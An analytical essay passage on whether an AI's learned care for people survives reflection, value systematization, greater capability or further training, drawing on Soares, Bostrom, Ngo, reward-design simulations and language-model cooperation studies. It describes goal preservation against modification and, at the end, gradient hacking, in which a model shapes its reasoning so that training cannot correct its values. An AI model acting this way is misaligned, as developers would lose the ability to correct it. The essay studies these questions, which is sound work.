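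The test most relevant to functional autonomy would train a model to cooperate, then keep training it after the reward for cooperating had stopped or begun to favour selfishness. Tennant and colleagues switched rewards only from selfish to moral. Their selfish model stopped acting selfishly within 500 rounds, and a cooperative model might stop cooperating just as fast. If it did, its cooperation would look like a learned tendency that still depended on reward. If it kept cooperating for much longer than the selfish model stayed selfish, its cooperation would be more firmly established, though that could still be attachment to the cooperative move.

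None of these studies took a model trained to cooperate and offered it the same reward for doing nothing. Tennant's games could have included a third move that gave the model its full moral reward but left the other player with no points. A model that understood this move would refuse it if it cared about the other player, and take it if it had been cooperating for the reward.

The third test has produced the clearest results. Two systems, the CoinRun agent and the utilitarian model, were tested directly in this way after learning a single rewarded strategy, and both continued the old act. Both were small, and neither had been trained on cases in which the old act didn't serve its purpose. A large assistant that has helped thousands of people with different problems has probably met many such cases, so these failures are a poor guide to how it would do.

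## Whether reflection or greater ability would turn care back into calculation

Even if training left an AI caring about people, it might lose that care once it began to examine itself. Soares makes this the fourth claim in *niceness is unnatural*, predicting that the traits an AI's makers hoped for will probably "get shredded under reflection".

People can revise their own aims too, but only within limits. The newcomer might add up the hours she spends helping the neighbour and decide to stop, but she couldn't simply decide to stop being fond of the neighbour. An AI that could edit its own weights, or design its successor, might be able to remove its equivalent of that fondness.

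### Soares's argument in steps

His main example goes roughly like this:

1. Developers reward an AI for kind behaviour because it serves the purposes they are training for.
2. The AI comes to value kindness partly for its own sake, but only when it is thinking about particular people.
3. When it thinks abstractly about game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, it reaches unkind conclusions, as human game theorists do.
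4. It notices that these two ways of thinking conflict.
5. It decides that game theory is right, removes its kindness, and installs other tools that do the same work.

The first four steps are plausible enough, so the argument depends on the last one. "The same work" has to mean whatever kindness achieved in training, such as winning trust. Soares writes that the new tools would do this without "mistaking the instrumental task for an end in-and-of-itself". But this is a mistake only if the agent still judges kindness by the purpose it once served. An AI that now wants people to fare well has no reason to return to that purpose. The sceptic who calls the newcomer selfish because favours first made her kind also confuses the origin of her desire with what she now wants.

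Game theory can't supply the missing premise, because it takes what each player wants as given. An agent can therefore accept all of game theory and stay kind. Suppose a player can give up 100 points to bring someone else 200. If she values his points more than half as much as her own, giving is the better choice by her own standards, whatever he does.

Soares admits that his specific examples are implausible. His broader claim is that small differences in how an agent settles its inner conflicts can lead to large differences in what it ends up doing. That claim doesn't depend on the fifth step, and it is harder to answer.

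### Why an agent would protect what it cares about

The main reply to Soares is that an agent which already cares has a reason to keep caring. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. He was building on Stephen Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", including one to preserve their goals, unless something counteracted them.

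Suppose someone offers the newcomer a pill that would remove her care for the neighbour. She values his having dinner at 10 and climbing the stairs at -3, so each Saturday is worth 7 to her if she refuses the pill. If she takes it, she will stay at home and he will go without dinner, which she now values at 0, so she refuses. She would take the pill only if she judged by the arrangement's old purpose, which was to get free Thursdays. Those have ended, so by that standard helping him is worth -3 and staying at home is worth 0. Soares's fifth step requires her to judge this way, but she has no reason to unless free Thursdays are still all she wants.

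This protects only what an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely drop subgoals as it learns more. If the newcomer still helps in order to get favours, reflection ought to end the helping. So it matters a lot whether an AI comes to care before or after it becomes good at examining itself. Soares also warns that an AI might find better ways to get what kindness brings before it values kindness for its own sake.

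Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change its own ends. In one, it has a goal about its goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. In another, other people have preferences about its goals, which it might want to satisfy or frustrate. In a third, storing a goal takes more resources than the goal is worth. Suppose care for one user affects one decision in 10,000 and is worth 100 units when it does, or 0.01 units per decision on average. If keeping that care uses resources worth 0.02 units per decision, the agent would do better without it. This threat is small when the care affects most of what an assistant does.

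In the remaining case, calculation leads an agent to acquire a new end. If possible partners can see an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with one that would break its word whenever doing so benefited it. The agent then has a selfish reason to make keeping its word an end in itself, and to let others check that it has done so. Soares had suggested that an AI with a readable mind could win trust without being kind, but a readable mind also makes it harder to win trust by pretending. An agent that values keeping its word may still not care about others, just as a scrupulous trader can be indifferent to how her customers fare.

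### Care that is silent when the agent redesigns itself

The reply assumes that the agent has settled goals and knows it has them. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI's care might be just as unclear to it, might cover only some people, or might conflict with its other aims.

Conflict between aims would not usually be enough alone to remove care. Suppose an AI always chooses the outcome with the highest total score, counting 3 for each unit of a user's welfare and 2 for each unit of approval. If it deleted the welfare aim, it would then choose outcomes with more approval and less welfare. It can already choose those outcomes, but doesn't because they score lower. Apart from Bostrom's exceptions, it would therefore gain nothing by deleting one of its own aims.

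An AI's care is less likely to last if its aims change with the situation, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect. Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. He compares this with the human desire to save a drowning child, which also depends on the circumstances. The AI might notice the inconsistency and either extend its kindness to people it can't see or discard that kindness altogether.

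Whether an AI keeps its care for users could depend on whether that care is active while it redesigns itself. Suppose the AI values a user's welfare at 10 when he is present, and counts the effort of helping him as a loss of 3. When it reviews its own design, no user is present and it gives his welfare no weight, so deleting the care looks like a gain of 3. If it gave his welfare even 40 per cent of the usual weight, deletion would mean a loss of 4 against that gain of 3, and it would keep the care. Weak concern that is active during the review can therefore protect care better than strong concern that is active only when a user is present. Similarly, a person who is moved to help her neighbour only when she sees his face may decide to stop when she weighs up the effort alone.

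Soares gives another example, which shows that the stronger motive doesn't always win. Someone enjoys making snide remarks about people outside his own group but has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection he stops. Reflection makes this person kinder, and it might do the same for an AI whose care was as faint as that doubt. Soares adds that some people read a little philosophy and commit themselves to nihilism. These examples show that reflection can go either way, but not how often it goes each way.

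### When several values become one

AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a more specific way for an end to become a means again. An agent starts with several values and learns to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader one. It has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. For example, someone who values honesty for itself may become a utilitarian, who wants above all to maximise welfare, and then conclude that honesty matters only for its effects and start lying whenever it is useful.

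The same process could change care for particular people in two ways. Suppose the newcomer cares about her neighbour, her son and an old friend, and also likes people in her street to rely on her. She might *generalise* her care into the wish that everyone fare well. The neighbour would still count, but only as one person among many, and if she could help feed ten people by spending her Saturdays at a food bank, she would stop carrying his bags. Or a wish for influence might *absorb* her care, so that the neighbour mattered to her only because he depended on her. She would then have a reason not to tell him about the stairlift scheme, since he might need her less if he used it.

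Ngo gives no formula, but an example with invented numbers can show what decides between candidate sets of values. Suppose an assistant has five values, including care for its users, and looks back on 100 decisions that it still thinks were right. The single value "everyone should fare well" supports 90 of them. "Have influence over people" supports 94, because helping people during training nearly always won their trust too. Each candidate set gains a point for each decision it supports and loses points for each value it contains.

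| Candidate | Decisions supported | Score, losing 1 per value | Score, losing 3 per value | Losing 3 per value, with betrayals counted triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all five values | 100 | 95 | 85 | 85 |
| Everyone should fare well | 90 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Have influence over people | 94 | 93 | 91 | 79 |

An assistant with only a mild preference for simplicity keeps all five values, while one with a stronger preference reduces them all to influence. The last column shows the result if the six decisions that don't fit influence were refusals to betray someone, and the assistant minds getting each of those wrong three times as much as other errors. General benevolence is then the best summary. So the result depends partly on whether the assistant's care affects how it judges a summary of its values.

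In the discussion below *Value systematization*, one commenter asked why an agent would make such a swap, since an agent that values several things and finds a simple rule covering them can use the rule as a shortcut and keep checking it against what it really values. Ngo answered that the old values are often unclear in new cases, such as whether a particular statement counts as lying, and that highly capable minds will probably correct thinking that doesn't make sense. Another commenter suggested that an agent could instead add exceptions one at a time, as chess players refine their rules with experience.

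The first commenter seems right about familiar cases. Wanting an old man to have his dinner isn't confused, so the newcomer has no confusion to resolve. Ngo's answer is stronger for an AI that faces questions that never came up in its training, such as whether it should care about a simulated person.

Ngo calls the idea speculative, and expects that AI systems may systematise their values less than people do, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data. But the timing could be awkward, because an AI could keep its original values throughout training and start to simplify them only when it encountered something new. Similarly, a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election.

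### A designer's reason to change the reward

Greater ability might threaten care even without reflection. If kindness was a shortcut for creatures that couldn't work everything out, an AI that can may not need it. Experiments with very simple artificial agents support the idea that kindness was such a shortcut, but not the conclusion that an AI that didn't need kindness would want to give it up.

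*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) treats evolution as a designer that has one goal and may achieve it better by giving its creatures a different one. In one simulation, a bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can't see the new worm until it gets there. The designer's goal is for the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

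A bird rewarded only for eating kept assuming that worms would be where it had found them before, and ate an average of 1.09 worms in its lifetime. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The researchers then searched for the reward that led to the most worms eaten. The best one gave a small weight to eating (0.147) and a large weight to doing things the bird hadn't done recently (0.989), and with this reward the bird ate 408.7. The designer wanted the bird to explore only so that it would eat more worms, but it ate far more when exploring was rewarding in itself.

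In a second simulation, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes, so the agent opened them even while they were empty and had already learned how to use them when the food arrived.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a similar bird could plan and searched for the best reward at each depth. This bird could always see the worm, but from some places it had to look eight steps ahead to find a plan for eating it. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. At depths between one and seven, rewarding exploration helped greatly, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. At eight steps or more, a bird rewarded only for worms already behaved perfectly, so no other reward could improve on it.

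The researchers expect the same pattern with other limits. For example, the right reward can nearly make up for a bird's wrong picture of its world. One bird had to get past a dark room where it couldn't tell two locations apart. When it was rewarded only for eating worms, it kept going in and out of the room and ate 0.014 worms per step. When its reward discouraged it from going where it predicted badly, it took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0903 for the best possible route.

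Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels making the same point about people. If we fully understood how the world works, natural selection would have favored wanting only as many descendants as possible. Because we don't, it favors wanting things that tend to lead to descendants, such as food and sex. Kindness could be another of these.

A sufficiently clever agent would not necessarily see through its substitute reward and drop it. When these experiments call one reward better than another, they always mean better for the designer. The bird that ate 408.7 worms earned about 60 units of reward from them over its life, and could have earned up to 9,890 from exploring. If it could choose a new reward, it would judge the options by its current one, which gives worms little weight. Greater ability would make it better at exploring. None of these birds could alter its own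 reward, so the experiments don't show what an agent would choose, but nothing in them gives it a reason to choose the designer's goal.

The designer does have a reason to reconsider the reward, since one that made up for weak planning may become useless or get in the way once the agent plans better. An AI company can retrain its model, whereas evolution can't remove kindness from a living woman. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for adjusting an agent's reward from experience it gains during its lifetime, with the designer's goals as the standard. A company might find that a caring assistant was useful while it planned poorly, but that a more capable one could pursue the company's goals directly, without advising any customer to cancel.

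### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Language models offer a rough test of whether thinking more makes an AI less cooperative. Many recent models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and researchers have compared their choices with those of models that answer at once.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests language models with two games. In the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally. A contributor loses 50 points and gives the other three players 150 in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can give up 100 points to give the other 200. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials of each game with each model.

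| Model without and with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off and on | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

The drop in cooperation is very large for OpenAI's and Google's models. DeepSeek's model barely cooperated even without reasoning. Most of these comparisons are between two models that differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. The Claude comparison is cleaner because it uses one model with thinking turned on and off, and it shows only a small drop.

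Li and Shirado also found that the same model, GPT-4o, cooperated less when they made it think longer. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 per cent when it reasoned in 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its answer and reply again cut its cooperation by 57.7 per cent.

In repeated games, the reasoning models' choices were not even good for the models themselves. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players, but the group as a whole earned less. o1 also cooperated more when it played with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o cooperated less.

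Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a 15-round game with seven players. Each player had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.39 tokens, while Llama 3.3, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed 18.71. People in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3.

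But within a single model, more reasoning went with more giving. The researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and it gave 9.28 tokens at the low setting, 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high. Because of the cost, they ran the high setting only once, so that figure is uncertain. Still, if reasoning simply reduced cooperation, we would expect the opposite trend.

Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer results are also mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent under the same rules and prompt. Greater ability evidently doesn't lead every model to the same level of cooperation.

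*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2025 result. All nine models except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. But when researchers told them how similar the other player was to them, they switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent similarity.

Calculation can explain that switch. In Tennant and colleagues' game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4 − 3p, so cooperating is better once p is above two-thirds. A purely selfish player could follow this reasoning, though the threshold depends on the payoffs. In the study, higher reasoning effort also brought the models' choices closer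 to the study's formal model.

### Why defecting in a game doesn't show that care was lost

A model can lose its care for others only if it had some, and cooperating in a game is poor evidence that it did. Llama's stated reason for one of its full contributions was that it would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, each token it gave returned only about 0.23 of a token to it, so leaving aside any rewards from the other players, giving lowered its payoff. A model that reasoned more carefully would correct this mistake and give less, without caring any less.

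*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports cooperation that looks more like habit. Without explicit reasoning, Llama 3.3 cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 100 per cent of the time, whether it was shown no earlier rounds or 80. In other games, some other models' cooperation collapsed unpredictably without explicit reasoning, so cooperation can also break down without careful calculation.

The game also may not affect anyone the model could care about. The points can't be exchanged for anything, and the other player may be another copy of the program. Even a model that cared deeply about people could treat the game as a puzzle and look for the highest-scoring move. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", although the instructions never told it to maximise its points. A model may also take a request to reflect on its answer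 as a sign that the answer was wrong.

Another result from the same study counts against interpreting defection as selfishness. In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42 of its 100 points on average. DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated in either of the other games, gave away about 28. A model that cared only about its own points would have given nothing. These models may be following a fairness rule when one player starts with nothing, and treating the prisoner's dilemma as a strategy problem.

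Cooperation can also be calculated. In one example from the April 2026 study of 25 models, a player cooperates in earlier rounds and defects in the tenth and last, when its partner can no longer respond. The last round applies the first of the three tests by removing the payoff for cooperating, and the cooperation fails it. Someone who looked only at the earlier rounds might have credited the model with good will.

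Researchers can study the reasons models write as well as the choices they make. *CoopEval* (2026) uses a language model to sort written reasons into types, one of which is wanting to raise the total payoff even at some loss to oneself. Sorting reasons is more informative than counting who cooperated, but a written reason may not be what produced the choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted reasons in a similar way and still warned against treating their models' behaviour as evidence of intent or moral reasoning.

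Finally, none of these games shows the lasting change that Soares predicts, in which the agent rewrites itself so that it does not go back to helping. Reasoning for 15 steps did not change GPT-4o's weights, and if someone asked it again without the steps, it would go back to cooperating about 96 per cent of the time. The newcomer might likewise talk herself into staying at home one Saturday and go up the next.

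### Losing care without deciding to

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 doesn't separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of different training. OpenAI trained o1 differently, and that training might have changed how it tends to act, apart from any thinking it does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), which compares reasoning and non-reasoning models over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, acknowledges that the models also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning.

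Reflection and further training threaten care in different ways. An agent that reflects judges its options by what it wants, so its care can influence the result. Further training changes the weights whether or not the model would agree to it. The newcomer is reflecting when she does the sums on Sunday. Two years of a rude and ungrateful neighbour would be more like further training, because they could wear out her fondness without her deciding anything.

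Ngo describes how training could narrow a value in this way and calls it value concretization. Suppose an AI has learned to want resources in general, and developers then train it on tasks where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources. If wanting money is also simpler for the network to represent, the broader aim may fade.

An assistant's care could shrink in the same way. Suppose a company takes a model that wants people to fare well and trains it further on customer service, where all reward comes from satisfaction ratings. Wanting satisfied customers would earn as much reward as wanting people to fare well, and might be simpler. The model could lose its broader care without concluding that care was a mistake. Bostrom's argument doesn't help here, because having a reason to keep a goal doesn't protect the goal if the model can't control its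 own training. The change could also be quick, as it was when Tennant and colleagues retrained their selfish model.

The two processes can also combine. A model may reason about how to trade off its aims in an unfamiliar case, and if its answer earns reward, training can build that trade-off into its weights. Ngo adds that a model might deliberately reason about its values so that training preserves its conclusions, which researchers call gradient hacking. A caring model could try to protect its care this way, but a model that wanted only approval would have the same reason to protect its desire for approval. If that model succeeded, its developers could no longer correct it.
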